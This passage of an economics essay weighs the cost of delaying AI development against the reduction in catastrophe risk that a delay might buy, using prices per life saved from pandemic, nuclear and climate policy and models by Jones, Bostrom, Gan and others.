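His full model assumes that the danger arrives after ten years and that spending can remove at most half of the 1 percent risk. Spending a year's GDP would remove half of that removable risk. Under these assumptions, the best amount to spend is 15.8 percent of GDP every year for ten years. He also ran 10 million simulations with different assumptions, and the best amount averaged 8.1 percent. It was zero in about a third of them, because the risk was very small or spending did little to reduce it. None of these figures counts future generations. In January 2026 he still thought the country should spend at least 1 percent of GDP, more than $310 billion a year, as Gilson (2026) reported for Stanford's business school.

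The 15.8 percent looks far too high even on Jones's assumptions. Spending that much each year for ten years would total 158 percent of one year's income and lower the risk from 1 percent to 0.67 percent. Yet he calculates that removing all the avoidable risk would be worth only 60 percent of a year's income. At $10 million per life, each person would pay about $88,000 for a benefit worth $33,000. That spending comes to roughly $27 million per life saved.

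The units appear to be wrong. The 180 in the formula is measured in years of consumption, so the 1.8 percent is a share of a single year's income, or 0.18 percent a year if people spread it over ten years. The full model also treats ten years of spending as if it were one. If the model counts the cost for all ten years, the best amount to spend in the baseline case is zero. With a starting risk of 5 percent, however, the corrected model gives about 8 percent of income a year. Jones's case for large spending can still hold, but only if the risk is higher than the 1 percent he assumes.

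### What the comparison with COVID-19 leaves out

The 0.3 percent in the comparison is roughly the share of people who died, but calculating a price requires the number of deaths that the lost income prevented. The estimated 860,000 lives saved in 2020 were about 0.26 percent of the population, which happens to be close. If losing 4 percent of a year's income lowered the share of people who died by 0.26 percentage points, a reduction of one full point cost about 15 percent of a year's income. Policy alone probably cost less, since it caused only part of the loss.

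Jones concedes that there is "little sense" that the 4 percent was optimal, although his conclusion says it made sense to spend it.

Jones also leaves delay out of his model, in which AI goes ahead on schedule and the only choice is how much to spend on making it safer. A delay would cost income by postponing whatever AI would add to the economy. Danial Lashkari, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, doubts that the two choices can be separated. In his *Discussion of “How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI’s Existential Risk?”*, Lashkari points out that most proposals for reducing the risk would also affect how AI develops. Jones's slides from August 2025 list slowing down as one possible strategy, but he has not calculated what it would cost.

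### The cost of waiting a year

Suppose AI would raise economic growth by half a percentage point a year, from 2 percent to 2.5. If it arrives a year late, the economy misses one year of the extra growth, and income is about 0.5 percent lower in every later year than it would have been. American GDP per person is about $86,000, so the loss is

0.005 × $86,000 = $430 per person per year.

Over 40 years, roughly what an average American has left to live, and at a discount rate of 3 percent, the losses are worth

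$430 × 23.1 ≈ $10,000 per person today.

The break-even risk reduction is the cut in the probability of catastrophe at which the delay is worth exactly what it costs. If the catastrophe would kill everyone, it is

(cost per person) ÷ (price per life) = $10,000 ÷ $10 million = 0.1 percent.

At this price, a one-year delay is therefore worthwhile if it lowers the probability of catastrophe by more than 0.1 percentage points, for example from 5 percent to below 4.9 percent. If the catastrophe would kill only a tenth of the population, the delay would have to lower its probability by more than 1 percentage point.

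For other delays, the cost and the break-even risk reduction scale roughly with the length of the delay. A two-month delay, about the median effect Lifland estimated for the 60-to-90-day waiting period on the automation of AI research, would cost about $1,700 per person and break even with a risk reduction of less than 0.02 percentage points. A ten-year delay would cost about $82,000 per person and break even at 0.8 points. Even then, the yearly loss never exceeds 5 percent of income, so the price per life needs little correction.

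The $10,000 cost depends on AI raising the growth rate for at least 40 years. If the boost lasted only 20 years, the delayed economy would catch up once its own boost ended, and the cost would fall to about $6,400. The calculation also stops after 40 years, so it leaves out income that people born later would lose. This is consistent with the benefit estimate, which leaves out their lives.

### The same delay at each past price

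The table applies the past prices to this delay. The prices come from different years, but they differ from one another by much more than inflation since 2020.

| Source of the price | Price per life | Break-even cut in the probability of catastrophe, percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Climate: average carbon price of $21 per tonne | $93,000 | 11 |
| COVID-19: whole response, rough average | $0.9 million | 1.1 |
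| Nuclear: US limit for controls on routine releases | $1.7 million | 0.6 |
| COVID-19: whole response, with lost learning | $3.3 million | 0.3 |
| Usual value of a statistical life | $10 million | 0.1 |
| Nuclear: value the NRC uses elsewhere | $12.6 million | 0.08 |
| Climate: $50 per tonne, counting only American lives | $18 million | 0.06 |
| COVID-19: school closures | $26 million | 0.04 |
| Nuclear: rough estimate for reactor safety rules | $127 million | 0.008 |

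The highest price in the table is more than a thousand times the lowest, so the table as a whole gives almost no guidance. But some rows resemble a delay of AI more than others. Climate policy mostly saves people in other countries, whereas Americans who delayed AI would also be protecting themselves, so $18 million is a closer comparison than $93,000.

The two highest prices are weak evidence of what anyone would knowingly pay. Officials who closed schools had no estimate of the students' lost earnings per life saved, and the $127 million figure depends on assumed accident rates. The table omits the German and Japanese nuclear shutdowns because they probably caused more deaths than they prevented.

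The COVID-19 average is more useful as a lower limit. Americans accepted a loss of income of about $0.9 million per life saved, partly through their own caution, and many would presumably have accepted more. A one-year delay that removed more than 1.1 points of risk would cost less than that per life. A delay that removed between 0.1 and 1.1 points would cost more per life than the pandemic response did, but would still be worth it at the usual value of a statistical life. A delay that removed less than 0.1 points would be justified only at the highest prices in the table.

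Comparing shares of income avoids putting a price on a life. Lashkari suggests comparing the delay with climate policy instead of the pandemic, and cites an estimate that the United States spends 0.6 to 1.2 percent of GDP on limiting climate change. The delay in the example would cost slightly less, about 0.5 percent of income a year, but its benefit may not be similar.

### If AI raises growth much more

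Half a percentage point is a modest effect on growth for a technology that may automate most work. In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones (2023) considers AI that raises growth from 2 percent a year to 10 percent. If AI did this, a one-year delay would lower income by about 7.3 percent in every later year. The cost of delay would then depend heavily on how the calculation values extra income for people who will be much richer.

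| Treatment of later income | Cost per person, growth of 2.5% | Cost per person, growth of 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Income stays at $86,000, as in the example | $10,000 | $145,000 |
| Income grows, and every dollar counts equally | $15,000 | $1.3 million |
| Income grows, and a dollar matters less to richer people (*η* = 2) | $9,000 | $60,000 |

The first two rows use a discount rate of 3 percent, and the last uses a pure time preference of 1 percent. The three methods nearly agree when growth is modest, but with growth of 10 percent the highest answer is more than twenty times the lowest. At $10 million per life, the break-even risk reduction then ranges from 0.6 to 13 percentage points.

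At the COVID-19 price of $0.9 million, the delay in the middle row would have to cut the risk by about 140 percentage points to break even, which is impossible. The calculation fails because it counts the extra wealth in the cost of waiting but not in the value of survival. In an economy growing at 10 percent, the income an average American could expect over 40 years is worth about $17 million today, so it makes no sense to value that person's whole life at $10 million or less. People set the past prices when they expected ordinary growth, so those prices don't show what people would pay to protect lives in a much faster-growing economy.

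A better method for very fast growth is to compare whole futures directly. In Jones's version with *η* = 2, the value of a year of life is 7 − 1 ÷ consumption, where today's consumption is 1. A year is therefore worth 6 today and could never be worth more than 7, however rich people became. After allowing for discounting and ordinary deaths, the future adds up to 325 without AI and about 342 with it. If AI carried a one-time risk of killing everyone, society should accept a risk of up to

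1 − 325 ÷ 341.7 = 4.9 percent.

Unlimited wealth starting tomorrow would raise the acceptable risk to only 7.1 percent. For 10 percent growth, the acceptable risk is 1.9 percent with *η* = 3 and 35 percent with *η* close to 1, where extra wealth keeps its value much longer.

These limits apply to a choice between having AI now and never having it. Waiting a year gives up far less. In the same model with *η* = 2, a one-year delay lowers the value of the future with AI from 341.7 to about 341.0, so the delay is worthwhile if it lowers the risk by at least about 0.2 percentage points. A delay can therefore be worthwhile even when the risk is below the 4.9 percent limit. For example, at a risk of 3 percent, waiting a year is better if it lowers the risk to 2.5 percent.

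Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, compare futures in a similar way and reach a much stricter answer. They consider growth of 5 to 40 percent a year after an AI takes over the main economic decisions, against 1.75 percent without it. With *η* at 1.5 or 2, they find that society should accept almost no risk of immediate extinction. If extinction were certain but delayed, they find that 30 percent growth would be worth it only if extinction were at least 196 years away, with *η* at 1.5 and a discount rate of 3 percent. With *η* at 1, 42 years would be enough. They conclude that the world spends far too little on AI safety.

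Growiec and Prettner's results differ from Jones's mainly because they put a higher value on a year of life. They set the value of life to zero at a minimum level of consumption, and their results fit a world in which people today consume about 47,000 times that minimum. With *η* = 2, a year of life is worth about 47,000 years of consumption, or more than $2 billion for an average American. Jones uses six years of consumption, which he takes from the usual value of a statistical life. With *η* = 1, Growiec and Prettner's scale implies about 11 years of consumption, much closer to Jones's figure, and they too find that large risks can be acceptable. Their stricter results therefore depend on a value of life that no evidence on people's choices supports.

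### Deaths while waiting for medical advances

Closing a business or raising the price of electricity costs mostly money. Delaying AI might also increase deaths directly, because AI could speed up medical research. Jones considers AI that halves the death rate, from 1 percent of people a year to 0.5 percent. With *η* = 2, the risk worth accepting to have AI rises from 4.9 percent to 29 percent, and with *η* = 3 it rises from 1.9 percent to 26.5 percent. Extra money matters less to people who already have a lot, but a lower chance of dying from cancer offsets a higher chance of dying from AI one for one. In SIEPR's *At what point do we decide AI’s risks outweigh its promise?*, he says that halving mortality raises the acceptable risk from about 4 percent to 25 percent or more.

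Again, these limits apply to having AI or never having it. For a one-year delay, the direct loss of life is one year of the lower death rate, or 0.5 percent of the population. In the example with modest growth, the delay would have to remove

0.1 + 0.5 = 0.6 percentage points of risk

to break even at $10 million per life, six times as much as before. Repeating the comparison of whole futures with 10 percent growth and half the deaths also gives a little over 0.6 points.

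The 0.5 points stay the same whichever past price we use, because we get them by comparing lives with lives. At the school-closure price of $26 million, offsetting the lost income takes only 0.04 points of risk reduction, but the delay still has to reduce risk by more than half a point in total. At the COVID-19 average, the total is 1.6 points. If AI would save lives on this scale, the choice between past prices matters much less than it did in the table.

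Nick Bostrom, a philosopher who has long written about the dangers of AI, gives these deaths even more weight. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom 2026) compares building AI far beyond human ability to a risky operation for an otherwise fatal disease. About 170,000 people die every day. If superintelligence could give everyone the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, people alive now could expect to live about 1,400 more years instead of 40. Building it would then increase their life expectancy even if it had a 97 percent chance of killing everyone, since 3 percent of 1,400 years is about 42 years.

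That result follows from the arithmetic, but it assumes that medicine will advance far beyond anything in the record and that the thousandth extra year of life counts as much as the first. When Bostrom relaxes the second assumption later in the paper, waiting becomes somewhat more attractive. He also counts only people alive today. Someone who cares about later generations has more reason to wait, because a catastrophe would prevent those generations from ever living, while a year's delay would only postpone the better future.

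The 0.5 points may be too high for a realistic slowdown. Many people who die in a normal year are old. If they would otherwise have lived 15 more years, and the average victim of a catastrophe would have lived 40, counting years of life instead of deaths would lower the figure to about 0.2 points. But if AI medicine could restore the old to health, they would lose as much as anyone else, and the figure would stay at 0.5. Exempting medical tools from the slowdown could also lower it. Jones's slides raise the possibility of focusing on narrow AI, such as systems for medical research, which might keep part of the health benefit while other development waits.

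Slow clinical trials don't remove this loss. If new treatments would take ten years to reach patients after the AI arrives, delaying the AI by a year would still delay the treatments by a year, from the tenth year to the eleventh. Patients would lose the same year of benefit, but later.

### How much risk a delay removes

These break-even figures show only how much a delay must achieve, not how much it would. Epidemiologists could at least compare infections in places with different rules, but nobody can observe how the probability of an AI catastrophe changes with an extra year of safety research.

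If a delay might do nothing, it has to lower the risk by more when it does work. For example, if the extra year has only a one in four chance of helping, an average reduction of 0.6 points requires a reduction of 2.4 points when it helps. A delay could also raise the risk if it lets a less careful rival take the lead. If the year has a 50 percent chance of lowering the risk by 2 points and a 50 percent chance of raising it by 1 point, the average reduction is 0.5 points. At $10 million per life, that is enough to offset the lost income, but not the lost income and the deaths together.

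Delaying AI also postpones any protection it would provide against other dangers. Bostrom expects well-behaved superintelligence to help prevent wars and counter new biological weapons. If the world faces a 0.1 percent chance each year of some other catastrophe and AI would halve that chance, a one-year delay must reduce AI risk by an additional 0.05 percentage points to offset the lost protection.

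The value of waiting also depends on how quickly safety research reduces the risk. Suppose AI starts with a 10 percent risk of catastrophe, each year of research removes a tenth of the remaining risk, and a year of delay is worthwhile if it removes at least 0.6 percentage points. The first year removes 1 point, the second 0.9, and the fifth about 0.66. The sixth would remove 0.59, so the best delay is five years. If research halved the risk every year, the best delay would be four years. If it removed a twentieth of the risk each year, the first year would remove 0.5 points, and no delay would be worthwhile.

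Bostrom finds the same pattern in a more detailed model. Both very fast and very slow safety progress favor an early launch, and the best delay is usually less than ten years unless the starting risk is very high. He expects the fastest progress just after the dangerous system is built, when researchers can test it instead of weaker systems. In his model, the best plan is therefore often to reach that point quickly and then pause for a few months or years before release. If he is right, a year of delay now could forgo as much benefit as a year of delay later and remove much less risk. But a developer with a finished system would face heavy commercial pressure to release it, so a plan to pause then might fail.

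Jones's model in *The A.I. Dilemma* leaves out progress in safety, though he noted that delay might be best until the risk could be lowered. Tom Houlden's *The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk* (2024) extended that model to include pauses. After correcting an error in the code in 2025, Houlden found that a pause was worthwhile under some of the assumptions he had tested.

### A scenario with numbers for safety research

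The economist Li Gan has modeled how much safety an AI developer could gain by reallocating its computing power. The scenario covers the 18 months in which AI goes from fully automating software engineering to outperforming top experts at almost everything. At full speed, half of the developer's computing power goes to making AI more capable, 5 percent to safety research and 45 percent to serving customers. Following a worked example by the AI Futures Project, Gan assumes a 75 percent chance that humans permanently lose control of AI during this period.

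*Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan 2026) describes a plan in which the developer moves computing power from customers to safety research, most heavily at the start. Customers give up 11.5 percent of the services they would have received in the 18 months, or about two months of service. The probability of catastrophe falls from 75 to 51 percent, or from 25 to 14 percent with a lower starting risk. The plan involves no delay, since AI still reaches each level of capability on its original date.

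Slowing capability research is sometimes cheaper. Customers wait longer for better models and for the computing power that the developer could give them once the research was finished. They lose little from the delay if they could not have used that computing power anyway. Gan estimates that slowing becomes the cheaper choice if capability research uses more than 64 percent of a developer's computing power. At least 73 percent of one leading developer's spending on computing power went to uses other than serving paying customers, according to its 2026 accounts.

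*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026), a companion paper, examines an actual delay. The developer first uses all its computing power for safety research and then develops AI at the original pace, reaching each level of capability no more than a year late. In one version, the chance of catastrophe falls to 8 percent, and customers lose 13 percent of the value of five years of service, including all the value from the first two years.

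Gan doesn't convert the risk into money, but an upper limit on the price is easy to find. Suppose the services were worth as much as everything the United States now produces, $86,000 per person per year. Losing 13 percent of five years' worth would cost about $56,000 per person. For a reduction of 67 percentage points, that is

$56,000 ÷ 0.67 ≈ $83,000 per life saved.

The plan without a delay would cost about $62,000 per life if the risk fell from 75 to 51 percent, and $135,000 if it fell from 25 to 14 percent. All three prices are far below any price per life that the United States paid in the pandemic.

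These prices are low because the scenario assumes that safety research works extremely well. If a developer devoted all its computing power to safety, the risk would halve about every three months. Gan fitted that rate to the AI Futures Project's judgments, and nobody has measured it. If the same delay lowered the risk by only 0.67 percentage points, a hundredth as much, the price would be $8.3 million per life, just below the usual value of a statistical life.

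A delay could also increase the total risk in this model. Some of the risk comes from training stronger systems, which a pause postpones. The rest comes from using powerful systems, and it continues every month. If researchers learn nothing during a pause, people face those extra months of risk and then the same training risk as before.

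## Whether past choices can set an acceptable cost

To use past prices in deciding on a delay of AI, we need an argument like this one:

1. Societies accepted some price for reducing earlier risks.
2. They knew roughly what they were paying and what they were getting, and they still think it was worth it.
3. The risk from AI is similar in the respects that affect the price.
4. The same price is therefore acceptable for reducing the risk from AI.

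The argument from past choices appeals to consistency. A voter who supported pandemic policies at $3 million per life saved but opposes an AI delay at $2 million has to name a relevant difference between the policies and the delay, or change their mind about one. Consistency doesn't settle which, since supporting the pandemic policies may have been the mistake. Even if every premise holds, the argument gives only a lower limit on the acceptable cost, because people who paid $3 million might have paid more.

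The first premise has the most evidence, but it doesn't yield just one price. The prices applied to AI above range from $93,000 to $127 million per life saved. The second premise could narrow that range by ruling out prices that people paid by mistake.

### Error or preference

The amount spent to save a life may vary widely because people want it to. For example, they might pay more to save a life from polluted water than from a car crash. It may also vary because governments never compared the two. Subramanian and Cropper (2000), in *Public Choices Between Life Saving Programs*, tried to find out by asking people to choose between programs.

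In late 1993, interviewers telephoned about 1,000 American households and described two programs that another state could adopt. One reduced pollution or a similar exposure, and the other was a public health measure such as cancer screening. Respondents chose the one they thought was better for society, assuming that both cost the same and saved the same number of lives. The interviewer then multiplied the lives saved by the rejected program by a randomly chosen factor and asked whether they would switch.

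When both programs saved the same number of lives, 54 to 72 percent of respondents preferred the environmental program. Most people switched when the public health program saved more. Subramanian and Cropper used the answers to estimate how many lives the public health program would have to save for the median respondent to find the two equally good.

| Public health program | Environmental program | Lives the first must save to match 100 saved by the second | Respondents who kept the environmental program when the other saved at least 100 times as many lives |
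|---|---|---|---|
| Smoking education | Industrial air pollution control | 159 | 21% |
| Colon cancer screening | Drinking water treatment | 107 | 27% |
| Dual airbags | Car emission controls | 83 | 30% |
| Pneumonia vaccines | Industrial air pollution control | 162 | 15% |
| Radon control in homes | Workplace smoking ban | 206 | 13% |
| Radon control in homes | Pesticide ban on fruit | 213 | 16% |

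When comparing two programs, the median respondent never valued a life saved by one at much more than twice a life saved by the other. Actual costs per life saved differ far more. The EPA estimated that testing homes for radon, a radioactive gas, and fixing those with high levels would cost about $650,000 per life saved, while programs to eliminate pesticide residues on food often cost tens of millions. If radon control is worth $650,000 per life saved, the median respondent's answers would justify spending about $1.4 million per life saved on a pesticide ban.

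The last column shows a minority whose choice hardly depends on the number of lives. If they decided policy, very high prices for pollution control would reflect their preferences. Subramanian and Cropper find another explanation more convincing. Legislators often vote on public health spending, and taxpayers can see the bill. Agencies write environmental rules, whose costs are less visible, and nobody has to compare the two kinds of spending. Nobody deliberately chose the NRC's falling price for radiation or the high price of closing schools either.

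The ratio of about two is imprecise because the share of people who switched did not rise steadily with the number of lives saved. Many respondents seem to have noticed that one program saved more lives without considering how many more. Many also expected pollution control to bring other benefits, such as cleaner air, which are good reasons to pay more. But preferences would have to be far stronger to explain the almost 150-fold gap that Tengs and colleagues found between toxin control and medicine, even allowing for the measures in their collection that nobody adopted. A high past price is therefore weak evidence that most people wanted to pay it.

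The survey also gives some idea of whether people would give up more to avoid a danger from AI that they never agreed to. People's blame for their own exposure to a risk had no measurable effect on the choices, and how easily they could avoid it had only a small effect. Perceived seriousness mattered most. If people rated a risk 10 percent more serious, a program against it could save about 15 percent fewer lives and still seem as good. The program's expected effectiveness mattered almost as much. People disagree about both how serious the danger from AI is and how well a program against it would work.

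### Whether people still endorse the price

In a Pew Research Center survey published in early 2025, a little over 40 percent of Americans said the pandemic restrictions on public activity in their area had been about right. Just under 40 percent would have preferred fewer restrictions and the rest would have preferred more, so about six in ten did not want fewer. But few respondents can have known the cost per life saved, and a general question about restrictions covers policies with very different costs. Support for the response as a whole therefore does not imply support for paying $26 million per life saved to close schools.

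In June 2011, Germany's parliament voted 513 to 79 to phase out nuclear power. When the last reactors closed in April 2023, nearly six in ten Germans polled for the broadcaster ARD said the decision was wrong. In Japan, a February 2023 poll by the newspaper *Asahi Shimbun* found a narrow majority in favor of restarting reactors, the first since the Fukushima accident. Japanese utilities have restarted more than a dozen. Both polls followed the rise in energy prices after Russia invaded Ukraine, so people may have been reacting to their bills rather than to evidence about safety. Even so, the shutdowns fail both parts of the second premise, because voters did not know that the policy would probably cause deaths, and many no longer support it.

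Older prices may also be out of date because people have come to value survival more than their incomes alone would predict. If so, a price from the 1970s is too low today even after adjusting for inflation and income. According to *The rising premium of life part 2*, a post on the forum LessWrong, health spending per person in wealthy countries has grown about 13.5-fold since 1950 after inflation, while income has grown only about fourfold. But medicine can also do much more than it could in 1950, so some of the extra spending reflects better treatments rather than a higher value placed on life.

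### Nuclear power as a warning

The economist John Cochrane thinks past caution was a mistake that governments should not repeat. On a Cato podcast in 2026, he said that "vague fears" had shut off nuclear power for a generation, which left the world with expensive electricity and a climate problem. He said Europe had also gone without the benefits of genetically modified food for a generation, and that campaigners are trying to stop children in poor countries from getting rice enriched with vitamin A. He would let a new technology develop and fix problems as they appear, as happened with aviation.

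The evidence on Germany and Japan supports him on the shutdowns, but he has less support on nuclear regulation in general, since safety rules explain only about 30 percent of the rise in American nuclear construction costs in one period. His examples are also selective. He lists alarms he considers false, such as the fear of a "population bomb", but not dangers like asbestos, where governments acted too late and many people died.

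Cochrane was responding to a public statement about AI that dealt mainly with job losses, and his advice to fix problems as they appear suits job losses better than extinction. A government can help displaced workers after it sees who has lost a job, and investigators can use what they learn from a plane crash to protect other passengers. This approach doesn't work if the first serious failure kills everyone, although it could still work for smaller failures that give a warning.

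He also asks advocates of regulation to identify a market failure first. AI risk seems to qualify, because a developer that takes a 1 percent chance of killing everyone would bear only a tiny part of the harm and so has too little reason to be careful. Economists usually justify pollution controls the same way.

Cochrane suspects that AI companies want rules partly to keep out competitors. Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, replies that researchers outside the companies are just as worried. In a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, most of them academics without company ties, more than half saw at least a 10 percent chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of control over the future. These answers make the worry hard to dismiss as a business strategy, but they don't show that the probabilities are right, and companies could still benefit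 from rules that respond to a real danger.

Cochrane's view of growth weakens the case against a delay, because a delay is expensive mainly if AI is as powerful as its enthusiasts expect. He doubts that AI will raise growth to 10 or 15 percent a year, since no earlier technology has done so. His host suggested that most economists would consider an extra half a percentage point a big effect. If AI adds that much, a one-year delay costs about $10,000 per American and breaks even if it removes 0.1 points of risk, leaving aside any deaths from slower medical progress.

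### Past behavior or the official standard

The economist Justin Wolfers draws the opposite lesson from ordinary safety decisions. In *How Much Would You Pay to Prevent the AI Apocalypse?*, published in September 2026, he argued that the reasoning people use to buy safer cars also supports paying more for AI safety. In his follow-up, *What's a Few Trillion Between Friends?* (2026), he considers what happens if a slowdown ruins the large investments already made in AI, and argues that the country should get more comfortable with that loss. He estimates that the investments equal only a year or two of GDP growth, whereas an AI disaster could cost quadrillions or quintillions of dollars.

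His orders of magnitude are reasonable. At $10 million each, the lives of 340 million Americans are worth $3.4 quadrillion. A total in the quintillions requires counting future generations. At $2 million each, the lives of the 800 billion future people in the earlier example would be worth $1.6 quintillion.

A delay removes only part of the probability of a disaster, so the disaster's size alone doesn't determine whether to delay. Wolfers's comparison shows that even a small reduction in risk can be worth trillions, but not that a given slowdown would reduce the risk.

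The mathematician Timothy Gowers uses similar arithmetic to justify safety research, although he is unsure how worried to be. Gowers (2026), *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, calculates that lowering the probability of extinction by 0.1 percent would save more than eight million lives in expectation. That would be worth more than $7 trillion even at the COVID-19 average of $0.9 million per life, but the 0.1 percent is an assumption.

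Shulman and Thornley avoid relying on past behavior at all. They think governments should apply the cost-benefit standard they already profess, even if they have often ignored it for catastrophes. Their calculation covers nuclear war, engineered pandemics and AI. It starts from estimates by the philosopher Toby Ord, who puts the risk over the next century at 5 percent for a full-scale nuclear war and at 3 percent and 10 percent for existential catastrophes from engineered pandemics and AI. If the three are independent, the chance of at least one is

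1 − (0.95 × 0.97 × 0.90) ≈ 17 percent.

Spread evenly over ten decades, this gives about 1.85 percent per decade. Shulman and Thornley define a global catastrophe as one that kills at least 5 billion of a population of up to 9 billion, so an American's risk of dying in one during the next decade is at least

5/9 × 1.85 percent ≈ 1.03 percent.

After allowing for people who would die of other causes first, they round this to 1 percent, about ten times the risk of dying in a car accident.

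A government could use the same method to value a policy. Suppose a program lowered the chance of such a catastrophe over the decade by 0.1 percentage points. It would save about 190,000 American lives in expectation, worth $1.9 trillion at $10 million each. A government that requires car makers to spend up to $10 million per life saved should therefore be willing to spend up to $1.9 trillion on the program. The program would lower each person's risk by less than 0.06 percentage points, so the $10 million figure needs little of the correction that very large risks require.

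The probabilities are the weakest inputs. Shulman and Thornley call the AI estimates the most speculative of the three, and leaving AI out would lower the 1 percent figure to about 0.45 percent. The result also depends on assuming that the risk is equal in every decade. Ord's 10 percent is the product of a 50 percent chance that human-level AI arrives by 2120 and a 20 percent chance of catastrophe if it does. If human-level AI were certain to arrive in the next few years, the same reasoning could put the risk this decade as high as 20 percent instead of about 1 percent.

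It's also unclear how closely governments follow the standard they profess. *Saying an old thing in a new way*, a forum post, applied the Department of Transportation's value of a statistical life to catastrophes. A commenter objected that the figure has little influence on the department's priorities. Congress sets the department's budget, and most of the money goes to projects, such as highway expansions, that increase driving speeds and distances, and so probably deaths.

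*The myth of wage compensation for hazardous work rears its ugly head* (2026), a post on a statistics blog, criticizes deriving the value of a statistical life from the extra pay for dangerous jobs. If workers with few alternatives take dangerous jobs for little extra pay, wages will understate what they would give up for safety. Surveys that ask people what they would pay to reduce a risk avoid this problem but have others.

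Even so, the official standard is a better starting point than most of the prices implied by past choices. Agencies state it openly and apply it to many hazards, and critics can challenge its sources. Nobody chose most of the implied prices this way. But the standard gives only the value of each life saved, not the number of lives that a delay would save.

### How AI differs from the precedents

The third premise requires the risks to be similar in the respects that affect the price. They differ in several of them:

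| | COVID-19 restrictions | Nuclear safety | Climate policy | Delay of AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence for the probability | Counts of infections and deaths | A few accidents in decades of operation | Temperature records and physical models | Mostly expert judgment |
| Can one country reduce its own risk? | Largely | Largely | Hardly | Partly |
| Who mostly pays | Workers, businesses and students | Electricity users | Energy users today | People who would have gained from AI, including the sick |
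| Who mostly benefits | Older people | People living near reactors | Later generations, mostly abroad | Everyone the catastrophe would kill |
| How long the cost lasts | A year or two, but decades for lost schooling | The life of the plant | Decades | As long as AI raises growth |

Because the loss would be permanent, the acceptable cost of preventing it is higher, by an amount that depends on how much people care about later generations. Shulman and Thornley suggest that citizens who care about those generations might pay for refuges that could help civilization recover from a catastrophe.

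A delay is also easier to undo than a launch, which makes waiting more valuable if researchers might learn how dangerous AI is. Suppose the risk is equally likely to be 1 percent or 7 percent, and a year of testing would show which. In Jones's model with 10 percent growth and *η* = 2, the future is worth 341.7 with AI and 325 without it. Launching now is worth 0.96 × 341.7 ≈ 328 on average. Waiting a year, and then launching only if the risk is 1 percent, is worth about

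(0.99 × 341.0 + 325) ÷ 2 ≈ 331.

Waiting is better here even though the testing doesn't make AI safer. This advantage disappears if testing would reveal nothing. The deaths of patients who miss a treatment during the delay are also permanent, which reduces how much it is worth giving up to wait.

*Uncertainty about the probability* affects the price per life less than it affects the number of lives a delay would save. In the studies described earlier, people paid between a few percent and 80 percent extra to avoid a risk whose probability was uncertain. The error in the probability could be much larger. Shulman and Thornley note that AI researchers' answers in one survey changed implausibly with small changes in the wording of the questions. If the true risk is a tenth of what experts estimate, and a delay removes the same fraction of it, the delay saves a tenth as many lives and is worth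 about a tenth as much.

A country has reason to give up less income for an AI delay if it acts alone than if it acts under an international agreement. A country that closed its restaurants in 2020 slowed its own epidemic even if its neighbors did nothing, but one that delays AI may still face risk from AI built elsewhere. Cochrane says that the United States can slow AI at home but not in China, and he welcomes that competition because it stops governments from suppressing the technology. If half of the risk comes from AI that other countries build, a delay that would cut the risk by 1 percentage point under an agreement might cut it by half a point without one, for the same loss of income, and perhaps by less if rivals take the lead.

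The acceptable cost can be higher or lower depending on who loses and who benefits. Wolfers expects most of the gains from AI in an unregulated market to go to the owners of scarce inputs, perhaps only a few people. A dollar matters less to the rich, so losing those gains would do less harm than the dollar total suggests. With *η* = 2, a dollar lost by someone with four times the average consumption counts one-sixteenth as much as a dollar lost by an average person. If all the lost income would have gone to such people, society could reasonably accept a much higher cost in dollars. But patients who die waiting for a cure lose years of life, so the acceptable cost is lower if much of the harm falls on patients.

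A loss that lasts for decades has to be smaller each year for the pandemic to justify it, because people who accepted a loss for one year have not shown that they would accept it for forty. Jones concedes that the pandemic was relatively short. Americans lost about 4 percent of one year's income in 2020. In the example with modest growth, a one-year delay costs only 0.5 percent of income a year, but over 40 years that adds up to almost 12 percent of one year's income at a discount rate of 3 percent.

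Countries could afford to spend more in total if they spread the cost over many years. Jones calculates that a country could justify spending about 5 percent of GDP a year for two decades to remove a 1 percent risk of death, but public support would have to last that long. Germany's support for closing its reactors did not last twelve years, and European governments are already weakening their carbon pricing. Delaying AI might be easier to sustain because incomes would still rise, only more slowly, and few people would notice what they had lost.
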